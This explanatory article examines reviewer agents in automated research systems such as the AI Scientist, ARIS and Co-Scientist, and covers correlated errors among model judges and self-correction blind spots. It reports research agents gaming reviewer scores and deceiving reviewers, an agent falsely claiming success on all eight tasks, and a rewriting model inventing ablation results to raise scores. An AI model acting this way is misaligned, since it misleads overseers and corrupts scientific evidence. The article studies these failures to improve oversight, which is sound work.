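# Reviewer and Critic Agents Built on the Same Model as the Research Agent

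## How automated research systems assign reviewing to an agent

An automated research system uses large language models to carry out some or all of a research project, from proposing an idea to writing and running the experiment code and drafting a paper. Many of these systems include a stage resembling peer review, in which a reviewer agent criticises, scores or ranks the research agent's work. The reviewer's verdict can determine which idea goes forward, whether an experiment counts as sound and whether a draft needs another revision. The two agents often run on the same language model, and researchers disagree about how independent a check the reviewer then provides.

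### One model in several roles

A base model is a trained language model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 or Google's Gemini. Training sets its weights, the numbers that determine its output, and these stay fixed while people use the model. An agent is a base model together with the instructions, tools and stored text that a program gives it. Several agents can run on one base model. A session is a single conversation with the model, and nothing carries over to the next one unless the program copies it. A reviewer agent in a new session therefore sees the draft without the failed runs and abandoned plans that came before it.

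Some researchers use "agent" more strictly. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) classes a model call that keeps no private memory as a module, so AI Scientist-v2, a system that writes whole machine-learning papers, has only one agent, its manager. By that test, a reviewer that reads one draft, returns a score and keeps no memory would also be a module. The looser usage is fine here because the base model and the text it is given determine the review.

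That text begins with the role prompt, which tells the model to act as author, reviewer or editor. In the AI Scientist, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI built with university partners, one version prompts the research agent to act as an "ambitious AI PhD student" who wants to publish. The reviewer's prompt opens "You are an AI researcher who is reviewing a paper" and then gives the reviewing guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. A language model gives a probability to each next token (a word or a piece of one), $p(x_t \mid x_{<t}; \theta)$, where $x_{<t}$ is the preceding text and $\theta$ denotes the model's weights. The role prompt is part of $x_{<t}$, so it changes neither $\theta$ nor the training data that shaped $\theta$. The author and the reviewer therefore share any misconception that training left in the weights, unless something in the prompt or in a tool's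 output corrects it.

Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024) found in *The AI Scientist* that adding one example review to the prompt made their GPT-4o reviewer about two percentage points more accurate. In *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), a "review designer" writes a new reviewer prompt at the start of each run, based on the research task and a description of the dataset. The reviewer may then stress causal rigour for an epidemiology question and novelty for a search for mechanisms. The system saves the prompt so that people can audit it, which seems wise because a model is setting the criteria for a model reviewer.

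### From idea to review in one pipeline

The clearest example is the later version of the AI Scientist, described in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026). It starts without a human-written code template and includes reviewing at nearly every stage.

In the pipeline's first stage, OpenAI's o3 writes ideas as short proposals that resemble abstracts, searches the literature, and revises the proposals over rounds of reflection based on what it found. Reflection is the form of review that takes the least compute. The model comments on its own text, usually with the earlier conversation still in its context. The 2024 version worked similarly and also had the model grade its own ideas for interestingness, novelty and feasibility.

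The system then runs experiments, which it arranges as a tree where each node is one attempt. Claude Sonnet 4 writes a plan and the code, and the system runs it. If the code crashes, the system marks the node as buggy. After a run, o3 critiques the code, and GPT-4o, prompted to act as a scientist, checks the plots for unclear labels, missing legends or misleading displays. If a plot fails this check, the system also marks the node as buggy. To continue the search, the system sometimes picks a buggy node to repair. Otherwise, GPT-4o chooses working nodes to extend by comparing their metrics, training behaviour and plot quality. The work has four stages: a first prototype, tuning, the main experiments, and ablations, which remove one component at a time to measure its effect. At the end of each stage, a language model picks the most promising node as the root of the next.

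These choices between branches get less attention than the final review, though they may matter more. If GPT-4o passes over the branch with the better result, that branch never reaches the manuscript, so no later reviewer can notice the mistake. *Agent Laboratory* (Schmidgall, Su and colleagues, 2025) gives a model similar power over code. The system carries out a human's research idea with agents in the roles of PhD student, postdoc and engineer. A language model scores each working program from 0 to 1 on how well the code and its output follow the research plan, and the solver keeps the highest-scoring programs and builds on them. Other code-search systems, in competitions with a fixed metric, use the measured accuracy instead of a model's judgment.

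In the *Nature* pipeline, a reasoning model such as OpenAI's o1 then writes the manuscript and revises it over several reflection cycles, using feedback from a LaTeX checker and from GPT-4o, which compares each figure with its caption. The finished PDF goes to the Automated Reviewer, which runs on o4-mini, another OpenAI model. It produces five reviews, each with scores for soundness, presentation and contribution, an overall score from 1 to 10, lists of strengths and weaknesses, and a recommendation to accept or reject. In a final call, the meta-review, the model acts as area chair, the senior conference reviewer who weighs the individual reports, and makes one decision. Because all five reviews come from the same model, combining them averages out chance variation but doesn't correct a mistake they all share. The 2024 tests were consistent with this, since combining five reviews made scores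 steadier but left accuracy about the same.

In one of those tests, Claude Sonnet 3.5 proposed a change to a denoising network and rated its own idea 9 for interestingness and 8 each for feasibility and novelty. The GPT-4o reviewer gave the resulting paper 5 overall and recommended rejection, citing thin theory, heavy computation, unclear passages, simple datasets and missing ablations. The manuscript also called an increase from 0.090 to 0.093 a "3.3% improvement" on a measure where lower is better, but the reviewer did not include this in the five weaknesses it gave. The developers read the code and found that one branch of the network used only part of its enlarged input. They judged that the reviewer had caught only some of the paper's true shortcomings. The author and reviewer ran on models from different companies, so a shared base model cannot explain what the reviewer missed.

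In the AI Scientist, the process mostly stops at the review. The 2024 design sends review scores back into the archive of ideas, but in the reported runs the developers generated ideas without waiting for the scores. ARIS, an open-source research system, has a full cycle of review and revision (Yang, Li and Li, 2026). The research agent submits a draft, some code or an experiment design, and the reviewer agent returns a score and a list of required changes. The research agent then makes the changes and resubmits. The cycle ends when the score passes a threshold (6 out of 10 by default) and every critical item is resolved, or after a maximum of four rounds.

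Other designs put the separate reviewer earlier. In *Advancing Model Research in AgentX* (2026), a system for recommendation software, an Assembler writes a research proposal and an Auditor reviews it in a separate context before any computing time goes to training. The review is meant to stop errors like that of one draft, which aimed at a different prediction task from the problem it was meant to fix. Automated checks confirm that the code a proposal cites exists, and the Auditor judges whether that code is relevant to the proposed change. *The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026), Sakana AI's successor to the AI Scientist, adds an audit agent that works on a read-only copy of the files and looks for claims that go beyond the data. The same system has a review agent that assesses each experimental design and then repairs it, which makes the agent a co-author of the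 design it approved.

### Four measures of a reviewer

Researchers test how well reviewer agents find errors and make decisions. Suppose a draft contains 10 errors and the reviewer reports 8, of which 4 are real. Recall, the share of the real errors found, is 4/10 = 0.40. Precision, the share of reported errors that are real, is 4/8 = 0.50. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.50 × 0.40 / (0.50 + 0.40) ≈ 0.44, and it is low if either one is low.

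Suppose also that the reviewer reads 70 papers that a conference rejected and would accept 28 of them. Its false accept rate is 28/70 = 0.40. A reviewer that rejects everything has a false accept rate of zero but is useless, so the rate should be reported with a second measure. The AI Scientist papers report it with an F1 for accept decisions, in which accepted papers take the place of real errors. By such measures, the o4-mini reviewer came close to human reviewers overall but accepted about half of the papers the conference had rejected.

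### Which model holds which role

Some automated research systems are, as reports often describe them, an AI that reviews its own papers, while others use a different provider's model as the reviewer. Co-Scientist, which proposes research hypotheses, uses six kinds of Gemini-based agent for generation, reflection, ranking, evolution, comparison of related ideas and meta-review. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues tested it mainly in biomedicine in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025). In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), the research agent runs on OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol and the reviewer on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The research agent may also put its candidate questions to a separate critic model. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) also uses models from different providers for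 its coding agent and code reviewer.

| System | Who does the work | Who reviews or selects | Same model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist, 2024 (Lu and colleagues) | Claude Sonnet 3.5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek Coder or Llama 3.1 405B, one per run | GPT-4o reviews papers; the author model reflects on its own ideas and text | Paper review: only when GPT-4o is the author. Reflection: yes |
| AI Scientist, template-free, 2026 (Lu and colleagues) | o3 for ideas, Claude Sonnet 4 for code, a reasoning model such as o1 for the manuscript | o3 critiques code; GPT-4o judges figures and branches; o4-mini reviews papers | Reflection on ideas: yes. Code critique: no. Paper review: a different model, but also from OpenAI |
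| Co-Scientist (Gottweis and colleagues) | Gemini | Gemini | Yes |
| Agent Laboratory (Schmidgall and colleagues) | One chosen model per run: gpt-4o, o1-mini or o1-preview | A language model scores code; the solver reflects on its own results | Reflection: yes |
| ARIS (Yang and colleagues) | A Claude model by default | A GPT model by default; the pair can be swapped | No |
| *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* | gpt-6.1-sol | Claude Opus 5.5 for the draft; a separate critic for candidate questions | No |
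| *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* | Coding agent on one provider's model | Code reviewer on another provider's model | No |

The 2024 AI Scientist used GPT-4o to review finished papers, which meant same-model review for one of its four author models and cross-model review for the other three. Its developers chose GPT-4o because it agreed best with conference decisions among the several reviewers they compared; Claude Sonnet 3.5 was too generous. They chose it for accuracy, so any independence between author and reviewer was incidental.

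The o4-mini reviewer is harder to classify. It is a different base model from o3, but both come from the same developer. Yang and colleagues define a model family as a shared lineage or provider, so they would place the two models in the same family and want a reviewer from outside it. Calling this "cross-model review" without mentioning the shared developer would overstate how much the reviewer differs from the author.

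### Five ways to be independent

Using a different base model is only one way to separate a reviewer from an author. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) distinguishes four dimensions of independence and adds a fifth condition, restricting information.

A reviewer has independence of context when it cannot see the conversation that produced the work. Song writes this as the difference between $P(\text{findings} \mid \text{artifact})$ and $P(\text{findings} \mid \text{artifact}, G)$, where the artifact is the work under review and $G$ is the record of how the author made it. A same-model reviewer gets this independence from a fresh session. The Auditor in AgentX has this independence, as does the ARIS agent that runs in a new thread and checks every number in a manuscript against the result files.

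A reviewer is independent in time if it reviews the work in a single pass, with no memory of earlier rounds. A same-model reviewer can also work this way. ARIS offers both a reviewer that starts afresh each round, to avoid confirming its earlier opinion, and one that remembers its earlier complaints and checks that the author has dealt with them. A fresh reviewer can't make that check unless it is given a list of the earlier complaints.

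The reviewer's position in the hierarchy matters because a reviewer that is subordinate to the author may defer to it. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, the critic only advises, and the research agent decides which points to adopt. The Auditor in AgentX must approve a proposal before it goes forward, and the agents in the astrophysics pipeline cannot alter the review. Any of these arrangements can use the same base model for author and reviewer. A reviewer with a formal veto can still defer to the author by approving everything.

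Restricted information, in Song's sense, means that the reviewer sees only the work, not the original request, and has to judge it on its merits. Several systems similarly withhold the author's framing. In ARIS, the research agent passes on file paths and a review objective but never a summary, because a summary would lead the reviewer to assess the author's account of the work instead of the work itself. The critic in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* sees five candidate questions without the research agent's scores or ranking. These restrictions don't require a second model either, but a reviewer that hasn't seen the original request cannot tell whether the work fulfills it.

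A same-model reviewer can be independent of the author in context, timing, hierarchy and information, but by definition not in model. Next-token probabilities depend on the text a model reads and on its weights. The first four kinds of independence all work through the text, and only a change of model replaces the weights. Reflection inside the author's conversation usually has none of the five kinds. Song adds that a different model does not guarantee different training data or uncorrelated errors, so model independence is a matter of degree.

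The scheme comes from a single-author preprint and separates factors more cleanly than the experiment behind it does. Most of Song's test conditions hold timing and hierarchy constant. The reviewers from other developers also differ from the author's model in capability and surrounding instructions, and Song concedes that no comparison in the study isolates the effect of the model. The scheme still works well enough as a checklist for what a given system separates.

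### Imitated peer review or a signal that can be gamed

Designers justify separate roles by analogy with human science. Lu and colleagues, in 2024, called reviewing a key component of an effective scientific community and set out to mimic it. Their automated papers and reviews would in principle accumulate in an archive much as a human literature does. Gottweis and colleagues present Co-Scientist's cycle of proposing, criticising and refining hypotheses as a mirror of the reasoning behind the scientific method. They also have some evidence that the critic contributes. Giving the Reflection agent access to outside search tools stopped the system from inventing hypotheses that looked new but were implausible. Because this improvement came with information from outside the model, it does not show what the same critic would add using only its own weights.

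Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) make the opposing case in their survey of the field, *Autonomous Research Agents*. They argue that these systems have a "verification gap", releasing code much more readily than the material needed to check their claims. Of the 24 runnable systems that the survey coded in full, 83% release code, but only 38% release the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run, and only 38% report any method for checking that a result is new. The sample is small, and Ding and colleagues treat the percentages as directional because their second coder agreed with the first less often on novelty than on released files.

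Reviewer agents are supposed to help fill this gap, but in their survey Ding and colleagues doubt that they can. A proof checker or a laboratory measurement gives a verdict that the research agent cannot write itself. A reviewer agent usually comes from the model family that produced the work, so the ability being audited can also be used to game the audit. An agent that revises against such a reviewer's score may learn to produce what the reviewer likes without improving a weak finding. Ding and colleagues see the same problem in debate among copies of one model, because a false claim that seems plausible to one copy will tend to seem plausible to the others. Juries of different models are more independent, to the extent that the models really differ. Only an external signal, such as an executable test or a held-out measurement, is fully independent. They cite an audit called EviBound, in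 which a research agent guided only by prompts claimed success on all eight of its tasks, but none passed verification.

Ding and colleagues say the reviewer usually comes from the same model family as the research agent. The seven features they coded for each system do not include the reviewer's base model, so this claim is their reading of the literature and not a count. Yang and colleagues make a similar complaint about earlier systems, but they are also recommending their own cross-family design. The table above suggests that practice is more mixed, at least among recent systems.

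Using a reviewer from a different model family does not remove the research agent's incentive to game the review. ARIS pairs models from different developers by default, but Yang and colleagues still found it necessary to add audits of the underlying evidence after community reports and their own debugging revealed research agents producing misleading experimental results. They warn that an agent pursuing a better review score will try to deceive its reviewer. A reviewer that reads only the manuscript can be deceived this way whatever model it runs on.

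*ScientistTwo* (2026), a Google system with an internal loop of peer review and rebuttal, provides some numbers on the dispute. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), an outside account, two AI reviewers judged the system's papers. The one that also works inside the pipeline accepted 92% of them, and the one that the developers had kept out of the system's development accepted 72%. The survey's argument predicts a gap in this direction, but a more lenient pipeline reviewer would also produce one. Nine human reviewers also scored 33 of the papers and put them on a par with accepted human work.

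## Why errors shared by author and reviewer limit what review can catch

### Slips and misconceptions

A reviewer built on the same model as the research agent has a fair chance of catching the agent's slips but much less chance of catching its misconceptions. A slip is a random error that the model would probably not repeat if it redid the work in a new session, such as a dropped minus sign or a result of 0.93 copied from a log as 0.39. A misconception is an error that training left in the weights, so the reviewer shares it. For example, the model might treat a non-significant result as proof that an effect is absent, or see nothing unfair in comparing a carefully tuned new method with an untuned baseline.

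As a hypothetical example, suppose a draft contains 20 slips and 20 misconceptions. A same-model reviewer catches 80% of the slips and none of the misconceptions, and the research agent repairs whatever the reviewer reports. One review leaves 4 slips and all 20 misconceptions, or 24 flaws in total. A second review at the same rate leaves 20.8 flaws on average. After $k$ reviews the expected number of flaws is $20 + 20 \times 0.2^k$, which approaches 20 but never falls below it.

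Now suppose the original draft goes to a reviewer on a different base model, which shares half of the author's misconceptions and catches 80% of the other flaws. This reviewer misses the 10 shared misconceptions and 6 of the other 30 flaws, so 16 remain. In this example, one review by the different model removes more flaws than any number of same-model reviews.

| Reviews of the draft | Slips left | Misconceptions left | Total left |
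|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Same model, once | 4 | 20 | 24 |
| Same model, twice | 0.8 | 20 | 20.8 |
| Different model, once | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| Same model, then different model | 0.8 | 12 | 12.8 |

Real flaws don't divide so neatly, but the arithmetic doesn't need them to. Let $a_i$ be the probability that reviewer A misses flaw $i$, and $b_i$ the probability that reviewer B misses it. With $N$ flaws, the expected number that both miss is

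$$\sum_i a_i b_i = N\left(\bar a\,\bar b + \operatorname{cov}(a,b)\right),$$

where $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ are the average miss rates. In the example the same-model reviewer misses 60% of the flaws, so two unrelated reviewers of that quality would leave 40 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 14.4. Two same-model reviews leave 20.8. The extra 6.4 flaws come from the covariance term, because both reviews fail on the same flaws. When A and B run on the same model with the same prompt, $a_i = b_i$ and the covariance is simply the variance of $a$, which can't be negative. A different model can make the term smaller, and could even make it negative if it happened to be strong exactly where the first model is weak.

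The example favors the reviewer by assuming that there are no false alarms, every repair succeeds, and a slip missed in one pass is no harder to find in the next. But it may also understate what the reviewer can catch, since a model that makes an error while writing may still notice it when told to check for it. Only errors that the model misses every time set a minimum number of remaining errors that more review passes can't reduce.

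Nobody can measure that floor from inside a system, because it consists of the errors that no agent reports. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes runs in which agents first claimed certified lower bounds for 269 of 289 benchmark optimisation problems. A later audit by agents found that the checking program had accepted steps it should have rejected, and a recheck left 188 bounds standing. So agent review can catch serious errors, and in these runs agents found every known error before a person had looked at the work. But no person independently reviewed the same material, so nobody knows what the agents missed. The runs also used OpenAI and Anthropic models to check each other, so they are not a clean test of same-model review.

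### The effective number of reviewers

Statisticians who run surveys have a similar problem. Interviewing five members of one household gives less information than interviewing five strangers, because members of a household tend to answer alike. The usual correction comes from Leslie Kish's 1965 book *Survey Sampling*. If $n$ reviewers each give a score with variance $\sigma^2$, and the average correlation between any two of them is $r$, then the variance of their mean score is

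$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(1 + (n-1)r\right).$$

A group of $n_{\text{eff}}$ independent reviewers would have a mean with variance $\sigma^2 / n_{\text{eff}}$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of reviewers:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}.$$

Ten reviewers count as ten when $r = 0$ and as one when $r = 1$. The effective number never exceeds $1/r$, no matter how many reviewers a system adds. For judging research, $r$ should measure the correlation between the reviewers' errors, since two good reviewers ought to agree when they are both right. In the 40-flaw example, the misses of two same-model reviews have a correlation of 2/3, so the two count as 1.2 reviewers and a hundred would count as about 1.5. The misses of the same-model reviewer and the different-model reviewer have a correlation of 1/3, so that pair counts as 1.5.

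According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, nine model judges once made the same errors so often that the panel was worth about two independent votes. The figure appears to come from an experiment at Apple. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave 1,000 short inference problems to nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each problem has a premise and a hypothesis, and the model must decide whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each problem, and Kohli counted a judge as wrong when it disagreed with the majority label.

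Across the 36 possible pairs of judges, the errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the formula gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18 votes. On a second task, choosing the better of two answers to a prompt, the average correlation was 0.440, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.440) ≈ 1.99 votes.

A correlation of 0.39 between judges' errors has large effects. On average, the judges were wrong on about 32% of the inference problems. At that error rate and correlation, when one typical judge is wrong, another is also wrong about 59% of the time, compared with 32% if their errors were unrelated. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 problems, whereas Kohli's simulation of independent judges gave fewer than one. All nine gave the same answer on 319 problems, and that answer was wrong about 9% of the time. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than the best single judge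 at 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%.

Some of this correlation could come from hard problems, on which everyone does badly. Kohli tested this by simulating independent judges separately on problems of low, medium and high difficulty. Difficulty explained only 6.8% of the gap between the panel and the prediction for independent judges, or 13.5% with ten difficulty levels instead of three. Kohli measured difficulty by how much the human labellers disagreed, so errors on a problem that is easy for people but hard for every model still count as shared. That seems right if the concern is that models share misconceptions.

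Choosing judges from different developers helped little. Errors were only slightly more correlated between judges from the same developer than between judges from different developers, by 0.047 on the inference problems and 0.109 on the preference task. These differences are rough because the panel had only two same-developer pairs. Still, the three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different developers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, 0.603. A panel with the best judge from each of the seven developers was worth 1.93 votes, less than the full panel of nine.

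Changing the prompt made almost no difference either. Kohli reworded the instructions, reversed the order of the labels and raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, and the panel stayed between 2.15 and 2.18 votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered this to 1.94. Kohli didn't test personas, and says they might change the correlations. This gap matters for automated research, where the role prompt is often the only difference between the reviewer and the author.

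Adding judges or using more complex voting rules didn't solve the problem. The first five judges supplied 90% of the panel's effective votes, and at this level of correlation even an unlimited panel would be worth only about 2.6 effective votes. Weighting the judges by their accuracy, or estimating each one's typical mistakes, closed at most 11% of the gap on any dataset. For six of the nine judges, dropping that judge alone raised the panel's accuracy.

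For comparison, Kohli estimates that ten human labels on similar problems are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes. People also make correlated errors, though fewer than models do. But the estimate treats all the labellers as interchangeable and takes their majority answer as the correct one, so the comparison favors the humans.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a somewhat better number from a September experiment on ten open-weight judges (models whose weights anyone can download). The judges chose between pairs of answers, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.206, which makes the ten equivalent to 3.51 independent judges. Treating their votes as independent would understate the variance of the average vote by a factor of about 2.85. On one dataset, whether judges came from the same model family made a clear difference of 0.19 in the correlation, but the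 ten were still equivalent to only 3.36 independent judges.

The same experiment includes a comparison close to same-model review. Two judges that started from Alibaba's Qwen model and differed only in the random seed of their later training had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. By the formula, a pair of near-copies is worth about 1.45 independent judges and a pair of different models about 1.6. A reviewer with exactly the author's weights is likely to be more correlated with the author than a near-copy is, so changing the model may help more than this comparison shows. On this evidence, changing the model is still a modest improvement, well short of adding a second independent opinion.

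Both experiments measure agreement among judges, whereas an automated research system depends on how far the reviewer agrees with the author. The results plausibly carry over, because the author can be counted as the first judge of its own work, but only experiments that swap the reviewer's model on the same drafts can measure whether they do. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cautions that a limit measured on one model is evidence about that model at that time. Neither panel included GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1, the models that did most of the work in that paper's runs. The paper concludes that reviewing with another developer's model reduces the correlation but does not remove it.

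### When two models give the same wrong answer

Two models with correlated errors tend to fail on the same questions, but they may give different wrong answers, and a reviewer that is wrong in a different way might still object to the author's mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models that are both wrong pick the same wrong option. It covers more than 350 models, using multiple-choice answers that two public leaderboards had collected, from 349 models on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 71 on Stanford's Helm.

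When two models on Helm both answered a question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question has three wrong options, so random picking would give 33%. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, models agreed on 42.3% of their joint errors, compared with 12.7% for random picking. Every pair of models on Hugging Face, and 97.5% of the pairs on Helm, agreed more often than chance.

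Kim and colleagues then fitted a regression to see which features of a model pair are associated with more agreement. On the Hugging Face data, two models from the same company agreed on 6.6 percentage points more of their joint errors, and two models with the same base architecture agreed on 7.6 points more. On Helm, sharing a company added 2.2 points. In a third dataset, in which 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, the effect of sharing a company was too small to distinguish from chance.

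Accuracy mattered even after Kim and colleagues had allowed for these features. On Helm, the fitted coefficients imply that two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree on about 13.5 percentage points more of their joint errors than two average models do, which is six times the effect of a shared company. On the Hugging Face data, the same calculation gives 5 points, slightly less than the effect of a shared company. The features in the regression explain between about a third and three-fifths of the variation, so much of what makes two models alike is still unknown. Google's text-unicorn and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. An author and a reviewer that run on models with different names may therefore still make the same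 mistakes, and the different names are only weak evidence that they won't.

There are three possible reasons why better models agree more when they are wrong. Kim and colleagues point to research suggesting that different models develop similar internal representations, which would lead them to similar errors. Better models stop failing on easy questions, and those they still get wrong may be the ones with a single tempting wrong option. Some answer keys also contain mistakes, and two accurate models that both give the true answer to a question with a faulty key would count as sharing an error. Faulty answer keys would not be a problem for a research system, but converging representations would mean that two strong models from rival laboratories could be worse at catching each other's errors than their separate origins suggest.

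Using the same data, Kim and colleagues made the most accurate model from each company a judge, grading all the other models against its answers. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one. This inflation was often largest for models from the judge's own company. Each judge also underrated models more accurate than itself, because it marked down correct answers to questions it got wrong. In a review of research, the first effect lowers recall because shared errors pass unnoticed, and the second lowers precision because the reviewer objects to sound work. A weaker reviewer from another developer could therefore share fewer of the author's errors and still raise many mistaken objections.

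Multiple-choice questions have definite answers, so shared errors can be identified with some confidence, and the samples are very large. Agreement well above chance on wrong answers is therefore good evidence that models share misconceptions. But the results measure how models answer questions unaided, so they should be applied to reviewing papers with care. Reviewing is easier in one respect, because the reviewer only has to recognise an error in an argument that is already on the page. It is also harder, because a paper doesn't come with a short list of options and a flaw can be missed in a fluent argument. Some of the worst flaws, such as a result that the code never produced, have nothing to do with general knowledge. Kim and colleagues also count only cases in which both models are wrong, so the 60% figure is not the share of an author's errors that a reviewer would miss. That share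 also depends on how often the reviewer is wrong when the author is.

### AI and human reviews at a conference

Evidence from actual peer review bears more directly on the question, though it is messier. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, studied all 75,800 reviews of the 19,490 papers under review at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. A commercial detector had classified 15,899 of the reviews (21%) as fully AI-generated. To check the detector, the researchers found 58 reviews that authors had publicly alleged were AI-generated, and it had flagged 50 of them.

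They turned each review into a vector with an embedding model, which places texts with similar content and wording close together, and measured the similarity between reviews of different papers. The average similarity was 0.486 among the fully AI-generated reviews and 0.467 among the rest. The difference is small, and it shrinks to 0.480 against 0.471 when only reviews of similar length are compared, but it appears in all 21 subject areas of the conference.

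The difference was much larger in a controlled test on 60 of the papers, in which Baumann and colleagues had reviewer agents on GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 review each paper and compared their reviews with the human ones. Two reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.882 when agents wrote them and 0.811 when the conference's human reviewers did. With only the weaknesses and questions included, the figures were 0.835 and 0.658, so the similarity was not limited to the summaries. An author therefore learns little from a second agent review. The agents also reused stock questions, and the phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers.

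The agents' scores also correlated more with each other than with human scores. The correlation was 0.49 between the two models, 0.15 between AI and human reviewers, and 0.14 among human reviewers. These are rough estimates because they come from only 60 papers. They also can't go straight into the formula for the effective number of reviewers, which needs correlations between errors, not scores. Two excellent reviewers would have highly correlated scores because both would recognise the good papers.

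One objection is that the agents are just more consistent than people. Human review is noisy, and Baumann and colleagues cite NeurIPS experiments in which roughly half of the accepted papers would have received a different decision from other reviewers. Disagreement has no value in itself, since independent random scores would disagree too. They reply that human errors are spread over people with different expertise and partly cancel when a committee combines the scores, while errors that come from similar training don't cancel. If they are right, averaged human scores should carry more information than averaged AI scores, even though individual human reviewers are erratic.

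To test this, they used both kinds of score to predict which papers the conference accepted. They measured the predictions by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen accepted paper has a higher average score than a randomly chosen rejected one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. On the 8,015 papers with at least one review of each kind, the AUC was 0.822 for averaged human scores and 0.710 for averaged AI scores. On the 1,850 papers with at least two of each, the gap was smaller, with 0.798 for human scores and 0.751 for AI scores, so some of the original difference probably came from how many reviews went into each average.

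Area chairs read the reviews before deciding, which complicates the comparison between human and AI scores. If they trusted human-sounding reviews more, human scores would predict the outcome better whatever the quality of the judgement. The detector also classifies only the text of a review, so a review labelled as AI-written may carry a score chosen by a person. All reviews together had the highest AUC, 0.884 on the 8,015 papers. This is little evidence that AI reviews add something to human ones, because the area chairs saw all the scores and the full set should predict their decisions best. Acceptance is also a weak stand-in for correctness, and none of these figures measures how many errors either group found.

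The paper's last experiment tests a weakness shared by reviewers from different developers. Baumann and colleagues had GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 rewrite the 60 papers in a single pass, using the AI review as a guide and running no new experiments. They tried four prompts and three reviewer models, two from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. The AI scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a 10-point scale, and increases outnumbered decreases for all three reviewers. Clearer writing may account for part of the gain, and a human reviewer might have rewarded that too. Baumann and colleagues also read the changes in five papers whose scores had risen by at least a point. In one, the rewriting model had added an ablation study with invented accuracy figures.

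## Reviewing its own work in a fresh session

A same-model reviewer can miss an error because the model lacks the knowledge to recognize it, or because the conversation keeps the model from applying knowledge it has. A new session can help only in the second case. To measure how common that case is, researchers have placed the same error in different speakers' turns, and have had one model review the same work inside and outside the session that produced it.

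### How the conversation affects the review

Suppose a research agent drops three of its ten runs early on and explains that they looked unstable. If the program later requests a review in the same conversation, the model still has that explanation in its context and is more likely to accept it than to reopen the question. A reviewer in a fresh session sees only that the table lists seven runs while the method section specifies ten. When people say that a model defends its work, they may mean only that its review continues a text that already contains arguments for the work.

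The length of the working session may also matter. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) puts a typical session at more than 50,000 tokens and the finished work at about 5,000. It cites research in which models did worse as their input grew. Chat models also receive markers that show which passages they wrote. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models rate their own earlier outputs more favourably than identical outputs attributed to another model. In a fresh session, the reviewer has less to read and doesn't see the explanations or the markers.

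### The self-correction blind spot

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) isolated the effect of the markers by placing a wrong answer to a question, for instance that 1 + 1 is 3, in one of two positions. In one condition, the answer is in the model's own turn, and the model continues writing from there. In the other, it is in the user's message, and the model replies. Because the question and the error are the same in both conditions, a model that corrects the user's error but not its own cannot lack the knowledge to correct it.

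The benchmark has 286 trivial questions of this kind, 1,313 school word problems for which GPT-4.1 wrote faulty solutions, and 448 harder problems with errors that language models had really made. Tsui scores whether the model still arrives at the right answer, and defines the blind spot as

$$1 - \frac{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{error in the model's turn})}{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{error in the user's message})},$$

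or zero if the model never corrects the user's error. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, solved 97.4% of the word problems when the faulty solution came from the user and 65.5% when it stood in its own turn, so its blind spot there was 1 − 0.655/0.974, or about 33%. On the trivial questions, where the model plainly knows the answer, the two rates were 99.7% and 42.7%. Its average over the three datasets was 41.4%. The average for 14 open-weight models was 64.5%. None of the 14 was a reasoning model, that is, one trained to write out long working before it answers.

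Adding the word "Wait" after the error and letting the model continue restores most of the missing ability, cutting the blind spot by 89.3% on average. On the word problems, the models' average accuracy was 18.3% with the error in their own turn, 79.6% when "Wait" was added, and 88.1% with the error in the user's message. "But" and "However" helped less, raising accuracy to about 60%.

Tsui traces the effect to training data. In four widely used datasets for fine-tuning chat models, the typical example contains no word such as "Wait" or "However", because people write and prefer polished answers. In two datasets generated by reasoning models, the typical example contains 30 or more such words. Fine-tuning a small Llama model on 5,306 examples like these reduced its blind spot by 76%.

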